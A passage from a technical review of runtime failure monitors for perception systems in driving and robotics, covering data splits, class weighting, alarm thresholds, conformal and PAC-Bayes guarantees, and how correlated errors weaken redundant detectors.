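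The 2,693 test images were new to both networks, so KGFP's AUROC of 0.929 on them is a fair measure of its performance. Reusing the detector's training images clearly did not ruin the monitor, but it may have made it worse. Zimmermann and colleagues did not train a version on held-out images to check.

Yatbaz and colleagues trained TRIM on 560 nuScenes scenes and used another 140 to choose its settings. They describe the detector, CenterPoint, as pre-trained but do not list its training scenes. Together, TRIM's 700 scenes contain 28,130 frames and make up the whole official nuScenes training set. Developers normally train CenterPoint on that set, so TRIM probably learned from scenes that its detector had already trained on.

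If so, the effect on the number of failures was small. CenterPoint failed on 14.1% of the frames in those 700 scenes and on 15.3% of the frames in the 150 test scenes, which come from the official validation set. TRIM's AUROC fell from 0.736 on the 140 scenes to 0.704 on the test scenes. Yatbaz and colleagues attribute this drop to chance differences between scenes. Choosing the settings on the 140 scenes would also have raised the score there, and so might CenterPoint's training, if it included those scenes.

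A small detector may have less capacity to memorise its training images. Becker and colleagues trained a monitor for YOLOv10-Nano on one set of COCO images and tested it on a separate set. For a given type of image degradation, the detector's performance curves differed by only 0.009 on average between the two sets, compared with 0.13 between different types of degradation. YOLOv10-Nano had probably been trained on the same images as the monitor, in which case memorisation changed its overall performance very little. But these curves are averages over many images, so they could match even if the detector failed on different kinds of image in each set.

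### When a held-out set made the monitor worse

Corbière and colleagues directly compared reusing the classifier's training data for the monitor with holding data out for it. Their monitor, ConfidNet, predicts whether an image classifier is wrong. It starts from the classifier's features and learns to estimate the true-class probability, which is the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. For example, if a classifier given a picture of a cat outputs 55% for "dog" and 40% for "cat", its confidence is 0.55 but its true-class probability is 0.40. The classifier must be right if the true-class probability is above ½ and wrong if it is below 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of categories.

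Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet once on the classifier's training set and once on a held-out 10% of the data. The scores are average precision at finding errors:

| Images and classifier | Training set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, fully connected network | 57.34% | 33.41% |
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | 43.94% | 34.22% |
| SVHN house numbers | 50.72% | 47.96% |
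| CIFAR-10, 10 kinds of object | 49.94% | 48.93% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 kinds of object | 73.68% | 73.85% |
| CamVid street scenes | 50.28% | 50.15% |

Holding out data made ConfidNet worse in five of the six tests, although the difference on street scenes was tiny. Corbière and colleagues say this is because a small held-out set contains few errors when the classifier is good. For example, a held-out tenth of MNIST's 60,000 training images contains fewer than 180 errors at an accuracy above 97%. CIFAR-100 was the exception because its classifier did much worse on new images than on the ones it was trained on. A held-out tenth of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 images contains about 1,700 errors, nearly as many as the 2,000 or so in the other nine tenths.

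The experiment therefore compares many unrepresentative errors with a few representative ones. It doesn't show which kind is better in equal numbers. Cross-fitting would have provided many representative errors, but the experiment didn't include it.

ConfidNet also depends less on errors than most driving monitors do. Its target is a graded number, so it learns from correct answers that were nearly wrong, which yes-or-no failure labels don't distinguish from other correct answers. When Corbière and colleagues used yes-or-no labels instead, average precision fell from 49.94% to 47.95% on CIFAR-10 and from 50.51% to 48.96% on CamVid. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), which develops ConfidNet further, also reports that the graded target helps when errors are scarce. A yes-or-no monitor might therefore gain more from a held-out set than ConfidNet did.

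Recent monitors are often trained on held-out data. Keser and Knoll divided KITTI's 7,481 annotated images into 60% for the detector, 20% for their monitor, LFA, and 20% for testing, which left LFA about 1,500 images to learn failures from. They did not try training LFA on the detector's images, so their results don't show how much the held-out set helped. *PRISM* (2026), a system for checking and correcting predictions, trains its error detector on held-out or cross-fitted predictions to avoid over-optimistic estimates.

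### Keeping each drive in one piece

Engineers need to keep continuous video sequences together when dividing the data, as Daftry and colleagues did with their forest images. A nuScenes scene lasts 20 seconds and has about 40 annotated frames. Suppose a detector misses the same parked motorcycle in 30 of them. If engineers randomly assign 80% of frames to training the monitor and 20% to testing it, about 24 of these failures go into training and 6 into the test. The monitor can then score well on the 6 by recognising the street, which will not help it on other streets.

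*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same mistake in an error detector for written reasoning. A random split put a model's first attempt at a question in the training data and its second attempt in the test data, so the detector could recognise the question instead of judging the reasoning. The solution was to keep all attempts at a question on the same side of the split.

Driving data should be divided by whole scenes or whole drives. Yatbaz and colleagues did this for TRIM, and they also filled the missing history at the start of each scene with zeros so that no four-frame window mixed two scenes. Cross-fitting requires the same division, because if a temporary detector has trained on a frame from half a second earlier, the current frame is hardly new data.

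Splitting by scene also shows how little independent data there is. TRIM's training set has 3,040 failures from 560 scenes, or about five per scene. If the detector typically misses the same object for several frames in a row, these may be only several hundred separate events.

### Giving rare failures more weight

If a detector fails on 1% of images, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time. Ordinary training rewards this, so engineers usually make failures count more in training.

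Keser and Knoll multiply the loss on each failure by the number of successes divided by the number of failures. With TRIM's training data, that weight would be 19,467/3,040, or about 6.4. Yatbaz and colleagues instead used a sampler that balances the two classes, together with focal loss, which reduces the influence of easy examples. If *p* is the probability that the monitor gives to the correct label, the focal loss is

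−(1 − *p*)^γ × log *p*.

With the common choice of γ = 2, the first factor is 0.01 for an easy frame with *p* = 0.9 and 0.25 for an uncertain frame with *p* = 0.5.

Balancing the training data changes what the monitor's score means. If failures and successes appear equally often in training, the real odds of failure are roughly the odds implied by the score times the real ratio of failures to successes. In TRIM's training scenes, a score of 0.5 from such a monitor would mean a failure probability of 13.5%, not 50%. Focal loss distorts the score further.

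The evidence that weighting helps is mixed. *Quality monitoring of federated Covid-19 lesion segmentation* (2021) found that classifiers with class weights caught many more failed segmentations of lung scans than regression models did. It attributes the difference to the weights, but the two types of model also predicted different things. Corbière and colleagues tried focal loss with yes-or-no labels and found it no better than the ordinary loss. Weighting can increase the influence of 200 failures on a monitor's training, but it cannot make them as varied as 1,100 failures.

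Later work on ConfidNet's problem has mostly changed the training method rather than the division of data. *Identifying Incorrect Classifications with Balanced Uncertainty* (2021) adapted focal loss to the true-class probability. Qu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation*, trained monitors to cope with changing failure rates. At each step, they adjust a temporary copy of the monitor on one batch of data and test the copy on another. On every other step, the share of correct predictions in the second batch is a random number between 0 and 100%. On the remaining steps, the second batch contains different kinds of input. If φ stands for the monitor's weights, *L*₁ and *L*₂ for its losses on the two batches and α for the size of the adjustment, training minimises

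*L*₁(φ) + *L*₂(φ − α∇*L*₁(φ)).

The monitor improves only if what it learns from one batch also works on a batch with a different mix of data. Qu and colleagues report consistent gains on image classification and on depth estimation from a single camera.

Another remedy is to induce failures by degrading images. Becker and colleagues turned 7,836 training images into 407,472 by making 52 versions of each, most of them degraded. The resulting set has many examples of blur and fog, but no new streets or pedestrians.

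### Testing again after every detector update

An update that improves a detector can make its monitor worse. Suppose a detector fails on 100 test frames, mostly at night, and its monitor catches 80 of these failures. Engineers add night images to the detector's training set. The new version fixes 60 of the 80 failures that the monitor used to catch, but it introduces 10 failures of a new kind, and the monitor catches only 2 of those. The detector now fails on 50 frames, and the monitor catches 22 of these failures. The monitor's recall has dropped from 80% to 44%, and the number of failures without an alarm has risen from 20 to 28. The monitor may also raise false alarms on the 60 frames that the update fixed.

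Lahlou and colleagues point out that a model's error on an input usually shrinks a lot once that input joins the training set, so the old error label is out of date. They therefore give their error predictor extra information about the current training set, such as how densely it covers the area around the input. In their experiments, giving the predictor only the input was not enough.

Monitors vary widely in how well they handle a change of detector. Li and colleagues' predictions of weather failures became far less accurate when they were based on another detector's results. Xia and colleagues had more success when they trained a monitor on the errors of one segmentation network, DeepLab-v2, and tested it on another, FCN-8. Its average precision at finding wrong pixels was 53.12%, compared with 54.14% and 55.53% for two versions trained on FCN-8's own errors, and 50.31% for FCN-8's confidence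 alone. This monitor generates an artificial street image from the segmentation and compares it with the real one, so it can detect a mismatch whichever network produced the segmentation.

Engineers can't predict which case applies, so after each update they need to run the new detector on the test recordings, label its failures again and measure the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate. If the results are poor, the monitor needs retraining on new labels. Becker and colleagues point out that retraining a detector changes what their monitor has to predict but not the procedure for building it. They repeated that procedure successfully for two larger detectors.

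The monitor's held-out images and the test recordings also have to stay out of the new detector's training set. That takes discipline, because the images the old detector failed on would improve the new detector most.

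## Setting the alarm threshold and measuring performance

The recall and false-alarm rate that engineers measure belong to the alarm threshold they choose as much as to the monitor.

In principle, engineers can use the stop-or-go rule to calculate the threshold from how harmful each kind of error is. But the rule needs a true probability of failure, and balanced training data and focal loss both distort the monitor's score. Engineers therefore usually run the monitor on labelled recordings that neither it nor the detector was trained on, count the alarms at each possible threshold, and use those counts to choose a threshold.

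### What 90% recall costs

CenterPoint failed on 15.25% of TRIM's test frames. At that rate, 1,000 frames contain about 152 failures. When TRIM's threshold is set to catch 90% of failures, it also raises false alarms on 64.2% of the frames without failures. Over 1,000 frames, it catches about 137 failures, misses 15 and raises 544 false alarms, so about one in five of its alarms is correct.

At this threshold, TRIM raises alarms on 68% of all frames and catches 90% of the failures. Random alarms at the same rate would catch 68% of the failures, so TRIM's advantage over chance is 22 percentage points.

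The table shows rounded counts for 1,000 frames, calculated from the rates that Yatbaz and colleagues published. The last column gives the extra false alarms for each extra failure caught, compared with the row above. The first row is compared with having no alarms at all.

| Recall | False-alarm rate | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Frames with an alarm | Alarms that are right | Extra false alarms per extra failure caught |
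|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.239 | 76 | 76 | 203 | 28% | 27% | 2.7 |
| 80% | 0.502 | 122 | 31 | 425 | 55% | 22% | 4.9 |
| 90% | 0.642 | 137 | 15 | 544 | 68% | 20% | 7.8 |
| 95% | 0.759 | 145 | 8 | 643 | 79% | 18% | 13.0 |

The last column helps with choosing a threshold. If a missed failure is as bad as ten false alarms, going from 80% to 90% recall is worthwhile, but going from 90% to 95% is not. At 99% recall, all versions of TRIM raised false alarms on 91.9% to 94.6% of good frames, which is little better than leaving the alarm on permanently.

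nuScenes has two annotated frames per second, so 1,000 frames cover just over eight minutes of driving. False alarms probably come in runs, and a driver would notice fewer than 544 separate warnings. But at 90% recall the car would still spend more than two thirds of the drive in a state of alarm.

If failures were rare, most alarms would be false even with a much better monitor. Suppose the detector fails on one frame in 1,000 and the monitor still has 50% recall and a 23.9% false-alarm rate. In 100,000 frames, it would catch 50 failures and raise almost 24,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 480 would be correct.

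### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC is the average recall over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. A robot operates at only one of these rates, and most of the others are usually too high to be practical.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can be misleading about performance at a particular one. With activations from all three points in the detector, increasing TRIM's input from one frame to four raised the AUROC by 0.013, but the false-alarm rate at 95% recall stayed at 0.83. Going from four frames to eight raised the AUROC by only 0.005, yet this false-alarm rate fell to 0.774.

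AUROC also doesn't show whether a threshold will still work after the monitor is retrained. Yatbaz and colleagues trained the best version of TRIM three times with different random seeds. The AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.003, but at a fixed threshold of 0.5 the recall was 66.1% with a standard deviation of 10.4 percentage points. Engineers therefore have to reset the threshold after every retraining. The rates in the table above avoid this problem because their thresholds were chosen on the test frames, which isn't possible in deployment.

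When a test scores whole runs of a robot, a monitor can achieve a high AUROC just by measuring time. A failed run often continues until a time limit, while a successful one ends early, so a long run is probably a failure. *EgoOddball* (2026), a paper on early warnings in robot failure detection, cites a study in which a simple counter reached an AUROC of 1.000. In the same study, the AUROC of a task-progress monitor fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when a control limited the comparison to early exposure.

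### Accuracy on the inputs a monitor accepts

Another common measure is how well the detector does on the inputs the monitor accepts. At 90% recall, TRIM rejects 68% of frames. It accepts about 319 of every 1,000, and CenterPoint fails on 15 of those. The failure rate is therefore 4.8% on accepted frames, compared with 15.25% across all frames, but this improvement is less impressive given how many frames TRIM rejects.

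Zimmermann and colleagues don't report what share of all images KGFP rejected. Their 5% false-alarm rate covers only the images in which YOLOv8 detected every person.

YOLOv8's reported recall is 64.3% without KGFP and 84.5% with it, which implies that KGFP rejected images containing at least 24% of the people. Suppose the test images contain 1,000 people, of whom YOLOv8 finds 643. The accepted images can then contain at most about 761 people, because 84.5% of any larger number would be more than 643. The other 239 or so must be in rejected images, and the true number could be much higher. The error-versus-failure-rate curve avoids this uncertainty because it gives the error for every share of inputs kept.

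### Safety gained, hazard remaining and availability lost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that report the benefit and the cost together. Engineers first define a safety score *S* and a mission score *M* for what happens after each input. The measures are averages over the test inputs:

- **Safety gain** = *S* with the monitor − *S* without it
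- **Residual hazard** = *S* with perfect perception − *S* with the monitor
- **Availability cost** = *M* without the monitor − *M* with it

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. In the simplest version, each missed failure counts as one unit of lost safety and each false alarm as one unit of lost availability. With these weights, TRIM at 90% recall has a safety gain of 0.137, a residual hazard of 0.015 and an availability cost of 0.544. Recall is the safety gain divided by the share of frames that are failures, and the false-alarm rate is the availability cost divided by the share of good frames.

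These measures are more useful when *S* and *M* describe the vehicle's behaviour. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes when its detector reports a pedestrian ahead. In each run, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while the program corrupted the camera image with smoke, glare, noise or another effect. The monitor checked the image's contrast and whether boxes appeared too suddenly, and any alarm stopped the car. The same 53 runs gave very different results under the two ways of scoring:

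| Scored on | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor detected 76% of errors, with a false-alarm rate of 9%. But it prevented only about four of eight accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. An alarm ended the run, so one false alarm near the start meant losing every frame after it.

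False alarms can also reduce safety. In another test, a monitor rejected unsafe landing sites for a drone in an emergency. If the monitor rejected every site, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. The safety gain was 0.805 when Guerin and colleagues scored each site separately but 0.108 when they scored the place where the drone would come down.

Later work has used the same measures. For example, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses them to test a monitor made of fuzzy rules. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the runway detector made an error on 20.2% of ordinary test images. Three monitors together reduced the hazard from 0.202 to 0.105, with an availability cost of 0.311.

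The monitors rejected 41% of the images and caught 48% of the errors, only 7 percentage points more than random rejection would have caught. The monitor that read the detector's internal features caught about twice as many errors as it would have by rejecting the same number of images at random. The other two, which checked the aircraft's position and the image's general appearance, were barely better than random on these images.

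The image monitor reduced the residual hazard to 0.000 in six of the 15 tests with corrupted images, but it rejected practically every image in those six tests. A residual hazard of zero is therefore of little use without the availability cost.

### Setting the threshold from held-out failures

A measured recall is only an estimate. A monitor that catches 29 of 30 held-out failures may still miss a tenth of future ones. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a small set of examples into a guarantee, and Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, used it to set alarm thresholds. They work with a safety score, on which low values mean danger. With a failure score, the method is as follows:

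1. Engineers collect *M* failures that the monitor did not train on, and record its score for each.
2. For a new input, a program counts how many of these failures have a higher score. Call this number *c*.
3. The monitor raises an alarm if (*c* + 1) / (*M* + 1) ≤ 1 − ε, where ε is a number the engineers choose.

The guarantee is

probability of no alarm, given a failure ≤ ε + 1/(*M* + 1).

With 99 failures and ε = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the new score is above the fifth-lowest of the 99. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the old failures and the new one is equally likely, so the new failure's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The monitor fails to raise an alarm only if that score is one of the five lowest, which has a probability of 5%. The formula gives a slightly looser limit of 6%.

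Luo and colleagues recommend using about 30 failures to guarantee a 5% miss rate. With 19 or fewer, their method raises an alarm on every input. They prove that no method based only on the order of the scores can use *M* failures to guarantee a miss rate of ε with a false-alarm rate below 1 − (*M* + 1)ε. With nine failures and ε = 0.05, any such method would raise an alarm on at least half of the safe inputs.

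One test of the method used a driver-alert system that predicts whether another road user will come too close. With 50 to 70 dangerous examples from nuScenes, the miss rate stayed within the guarantee and the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. The system used the positions and paths recorded in the dataset's annotations, so the test did not cover objects that a detector had missed. For a network that predicts whether a robot's grasp will succeed, an ε of 0.05 gave a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 11%.

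Luo and colleagues then replaced the grasp network's score with random numbers. The miss rate still met the guarantee, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%. The same threshold-setting method could give TRIM a guaranteed miss rate of about 5%, but it would still raise false alarms on three quarters of good frames.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible sets of held-out failures, and an engineer has only one set. Suppose it contains 19 failures and the threshold is the lowest of their scores. On average, a new failure has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring below the threshold and being missed. But if all 19 came from the top 90% of failure scores, the threshold will miss more than 10% of new failures. The probability of this is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%.

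This variation wasn't small on one driving dataset that Luo and colleagues tested. Over 100 random splits at ε = 0.06, the miss rate had a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points around a rate of about 6%, although some of that spread comes from the limited number of failures in each test set. Luo and colleagues argue that the variation is small in practice, citing the equivalent variance of 0.0014.

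The guarantee applies to each failure separately and doesn't rule out many missed alarms at once. Luo and colleagues consider this acceptable for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet.

### A bound for the monitor that engineers actually have

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) argue that many of the monitors conformal prediction produces will exceed the promised miss rate. They therefore use PAC-Bayes theory instead, which gives a bound that holds with high probability for the particular training set.

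Their method trains a probability distribution over the weights of a network, and draws a monitor from it. It starts from a distribution fixed in advance, called the prior. With *N* training environments, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

expected error ≤ training error + √[(KL + ln(2√*N*/δ)) / (2*N*)].

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior. A larger KL weakens the guarantee. With 10,000 environments and δ = 0.01, the added term is 2.2 percentage points if KL is 0 and 5.5 points if KL is 50.

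The error here counts misses and false alarms together, so a monitor that never raises an alarm can still score well when failures are rare. Farid and colleagues therefore derived a second bound, with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

(1 − λ) × miss rate + λ × false-alarm rate ≤ the same sum on the training data + *R*_λ,

where *R*_λ = (5/3) × √[(1 − *p*) ln(2/δ) / (*Np*)] + *C*_λ × (the square-root term of the first bound).

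Here *p* is a cautious estimate of the share of the rarer outcome, usually failure. *C*_λ equals λ/*p*₀ + (1 − λ)/*p*₁, where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are cautious estimates of the shares of successes and failures. Setting λ to 0 gives a bound on the miss rate alone.

Both terms grow as failures become rarer. With 10,000 environments and δ = 0.01, the first term is 6.6 percentage points if a quarter of the runs fail, but more than 100 percentage points if one run in 1,000 fails, which makes the bound useless. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees are hard to get for a robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time.

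The test used a drone that avoids obstacles using depth images. The monitor received the last four images and had to predict a crash half a second ahead, the time the drone needs to stop. Training used 10,000 simulated environments for the prior and another 10,000 for the final distribution.

| Obstacles | Crash rate without monitor (simulated) | Bound on monitor's error | Error in simulation | Error in 15 real flights |
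|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placed at random | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 6.7% |
| Hidden behind others | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 13.3% |

The three errors in the 30 real flights were all false alarms. However, only 11 of the flights would have ended in a crash, and a predictor with a true miss rate of over 20% could still catch all 11. A program also generated the depth images from obstacle positions measured by motion capture, so the flights did not include a real camera's failures.

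The group also trained monitors for a robot arm that picks up mugs. In one setting, the bound was 13.0% and the error in simulation was 10.1%, but the monitor was wrong in 4 of 30 real trials, or 13.3%. To explain the higher error in real trials, Farid and colleagues point to the small number of trials and to differences between simulated and real images.

The choice between the two methods depends largely on how many failures are available. Luo and colleagues calculate that a standard bound for one fixed threshold needs ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) failures, which is about 600 for a margin ε of 5% and a confidence level 1 − δ of 95%. Fewer failures are enough if the monitor misses none of them. If a fixed threshold catches all of 59 new, independent failures, engineers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is less than 0.05. If it misses one, they need to test it on more failures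 to support the same claim.

### Newer ways to calibrate

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses the same few failures to build and calibrate the monitor. A person watches the robot and stops each run when it first becomes unsafe. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever the robot's state is within a distance *r* of any of the *N* recorded unsafe states.

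A program measures the distance from each unsafe state to its nearest neighbour among the others and sets *r* to the *k*th smallest distance, where *k* is (*N* + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. With 25 unsafe states and ε = 0.2, *k* is 21. Since *k* can't exceed *N*, the lowest miss rate that 25 states can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%.

If a share β of runs becomes unsafe, at most εβ of all runs become unsafe without an alarm. In one simulation, a quadcopter crashed into obstacles unknown to its controller in 52% of runs, so an ε of 0.2 limits crashes without an alarm to 10.4% of runs. With the warning system, 50 test flights had no collisions, though alarms were frequent. Under the guarantee, an alarm in the final unsafe state counts as a success, even if it comes too late to help. Feldman and colleagues suggest marking a state several steps before the failure instead.

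Most of the 2026 work concerns robots that learn whole tasks. Successive moments in a run are not independent, so *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates on whole runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) takes the highest score in each calibration run and sets the threshold at the 0.9 quantile of these values. About one in ten runs like those used for calibration will then trigger an alarm, but this threshold doesn't limit the share of failures missed.

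*Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) uses a similar threshold, calibrated on 20 runs per task. On nine simulated tasks, its monitor correctly predicted the outcome of 79.4% of runs, and its average detection time was 47% of the maximum run length. The robot succeeded in 30% to 70% of runs on each task, so always predicting the more common outcome would have been right in 50% to 70% of runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* points out that a monitor can score well on detection time by raising an alarm immediately on every run.

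### When conditions change

Conformal and PAC-Bayes guarantees both assume that future failures resemble the recorded ones. Suppose engineers calibrate a monitor on daytime failures and the car then drives at night. If 30% of the night-time failures score below the alarm threshold, the monitor will miss them regardless of the guarantee. Luo and colleagues mixed all their data before splitting it at random, so their calibration and test examples were alike by design. Their results confirm the mathematics but don't show how well the method would work in a new city.

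A change in how often failures happen does less harm because the conformal threshold depends only on the scores of failures. If failures become rarer, the guarantee on the miss rate still holds, although a larger share of the alarms will be false. If the failures themselves change, engineers can collect a few dozen new ones and reset the threshold, whereas the PAC-Bayes method would need thousands of new environments.

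Even without any shift, a monitor with a low average miss rate can miss dangerously many failures in one condition. If a tenth of all failures happen in rain, a monitor could miss 32% of those and 2% of the rest and still have an overall miss rate of 5%. Luo and colleagues leave to future work a guarantee that holds separately for rain and dry weather.

The guarantees also cover only labelled failures. An error that the detector shares with the reference is not labelled as a failure, so a monitor can miss every such error and still meet its guarantee.

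## Calculating how shared errors weaken a monitor

For safety, the most important number is how often the monitored system fails without an alarm:

undetected failure rate = failure rate × monitor's miss rate on those failures.

If a detector fails on one input in 1,000 and its monitor misses 10% of those failures, one input in 10,000 has an undetected failure.

This formula does not assume that the two components' errors are independent. A miss rate measured on a fair sample of the detector's real failures already includes the effect of every shared error. Independence matters when engineers have too few real failures and must estimate the miss rate another way.

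### Miss rates from easy or artificial failures

Engineers can cause failures on purpose by blurring images, covering the lens or adding artificial fog. Suppose a monitor misses only 2% of the failures they cause this way. On the road, 70% of the detector's failures come from similarly bad images, but the other 30% involve half-hidden pedestrians in sharp images, and the monitor misses 60% of those. Its real miss rate is

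0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 60% = 19.4%,

so there will be almost ten times as many undetected failures as the test suggested. The runway detector's image monitor had a similar weakness, since it caught errors on corrupted images but was barely better than random on ordinary ones.

A miss rate measured on real failures can also be too low, because engineers collect only the failures that a driver, a lidar or another reference reveals, and those may be easier than average for the monitor to detect.

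Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) warn in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* that the known limits of fault-injection experiments, in which engineers deliberately cause faults, may apply to autonomous vehicles.

### What a small correlation does

Engineers can measure each component's error rate separately and multiply the two to estimate how often both are wrong, but the result is correct only if the errors are independent. In the simplest case, two detectors, A and B, are each wrong on a share *p* of inputs.

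Let *X* be 1 when A is wrong and 0 otherwise, and let *Y* be the same for B. Each has a mean of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The product *XY* is 1 only when both are wrong, so its mean is the probability of a shared error. The Pearson correlation between *X* and *Y* is therefore

ρ = [P(both wrong) − *p*²] / [*p*(1 − *p*)],

which rearranges to

P(both wrong) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

Dividing by *p* gives the probability that B is wrong when A is wrong, which is *p* + ρ(1 − *p*). If errors are rare, this is close to ρ itself unless ρ is also tiny. With *p* = 0.001, the results are:

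| Error correlation ρ | Both wrong, per million inputs | Chance that B is wrong when A is wrong | Reduction in errors from adding B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000-fold |
| 0.01 | 11 | 1.1% | 91-fold |
| 0.5 | 500 | 50% | 2-fold |

Here, a correlation of 0.01, which would be negligible in most fields, makes shared errors 11 times as common as independence predicts. Better detectors do not solve the problem. If both error rates fall to 0.0001 and ρ stays at 0.01, the ratio rises to about 100.

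Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) point out in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* that a correlation of 0.01 limits the benefit of a second component to about 100-fold, however reliable the two are. ρ has to be about as small as *p* for the second component to give most of the benefit of independence. They add that correlations that low are rare, and those they measured between image classifiers were much higher.

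### Why separately built components fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before neural networks were common. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without communicating, and the system takes a majority vote of the results. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why such programs tend to fail together even if the teams work independently.

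Their model starts from all the programs that developers might write for a task. Each input *x* has a difficulty θ(*x*), the share of those programs that fail on it. If two teams each produce a program at random from this population, both programs fail on input *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

Independence predicts only the first term, (mean of θ)². The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes shared failures more common than independence predicts.

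The model fits neural networks well, because a trained network depends partly on its random starting weights and on which images happened to be in its training data. Suppose 99% of inputs are easy, with an error probability of 0.001, and 1% are hard, with an error probability of 0.5. The hard inputs might be dark streets. Then:

- Each detector's error rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599.
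- Independence predicts that both are wrong on 0.00599² of inputs, or 36 in a million.
- Both are actually wrong on 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² of inputs, or about 2,500 in a million.

Shared errors are about 70 times as common as they would be if the two detectors erred independently. Only 1% of inputs are hard, but when detector A makes an error, there is an 83% chance that the input is hard, and therefore a 42% chance that detector B is wrong too.

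Less extreme differences in difficulty between inputs also matter. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail, and about 99% of inputs cause no failures. If programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would fail less often than a single program by more than five orders of magnitude. In the model, the reduction is only about two orders of magnitude. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real difficulty and chose these numbers for illustration.

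Experiments soon supported the theory. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research, describes how Knight and Leveson (1986) ran 27 separately written programs on a million test cases. The programs failed together far too often for their failures to be independent. Groups of three that took a majority vote were still ten times as reliable as single programs on average, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

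Eckhardt and Lee's formula likewise describes an average over many possible pairs, so a particular pair might never fail on the same input. The formula can also underestimate joint failures, because it assumes that the programs fail independently on any given input. Two detectors trained on the same images may have learned the same mistake, and would then fail together more often than θ(*x*)² implies.

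The review describes difficulty as practically impossible to estimate, because that would take many separately written programs. This is less of an obstacle with neural networks, since training a detector 20 times is much cheaper than hiring 20 teams. Engineers could count how many of the 20 versions fail on each test image, but this would not show how difficult situations missing from the test set are.

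### Different methods can do better than independence

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population, so the same inputs are difficult for both. Littlewood and Miller removed this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). If teams use different methods, A and B, each method has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

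A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose a camera-based detector has an error probability of 0.1 in the dark, which makes up 10% of driving, and 0.001 elsewhere. A radar-based detector has the same two error probabilities, but its hard inputs are a different 10% of driving, near large metal structures. Each detector is wrong on 1.09% of inputs. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 119 inputs per million. They are actually both wrong on about 21. If the radar's hard inputs were the same dark streets as the camera's, they would both be wrong on about 1,000.

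The two pairs have the same individual error rates, but one has almost 50 times as many shared errors as the other. Individual rates are therefore a poor guide to how well a pair will work. Using a different method doesn't guarantee a negative covariance either, because a pedestrian behind a parked van may be hard to detect with any sensor.

### A monitor does not have to find the pedestrian

If an alarm depends on two detectors disagreeing, it can reveal a missed pedestrian only when the second detector finds that pedestrian. A monitor only has to recognise that the detector is likely to fail, so darkness that makes both detectors miss the pedestrian may itself trigger the monitor.

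Let φ(*x*) be the probability that the monitor stays silent on input *x*. If the detector and the monitor are independent on any given input, Littlewood and Miller's formula becomes

undetected failure rate = (mean of θ) × (mean of φ) + covariance of θ and φ.

A useful monitor makes the covariance strongly negative by staying silent on easy inputs and raising alarms on hard ones. Take the earlier example, in which 1% of inputs are dark streets, and add a monitor that raises an alarm on 95% of dark streets and 5% of other inputs:

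| | Second detector | Monitor that recognises dark streets |
|---|---|---|
| Failures missed on dark streets | 50% | 5% |
| Failures missed elsewhere | 0.1% | 95% |
| Failures missed overall | 42% | 20% |

The monitor misses fewer than half as many failures as the second detector, even though it can't detect pedestrians. The tradeoff is a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

This advantage disappears if the monitor can't recognise what makes an input hard. Suppose half of the hard inputs are clear images with a half-hidden pedestrian instead of dark streets, and the monitor treats them as ordinary. It then misses 57% of all failures, while the second detector misses 42%.

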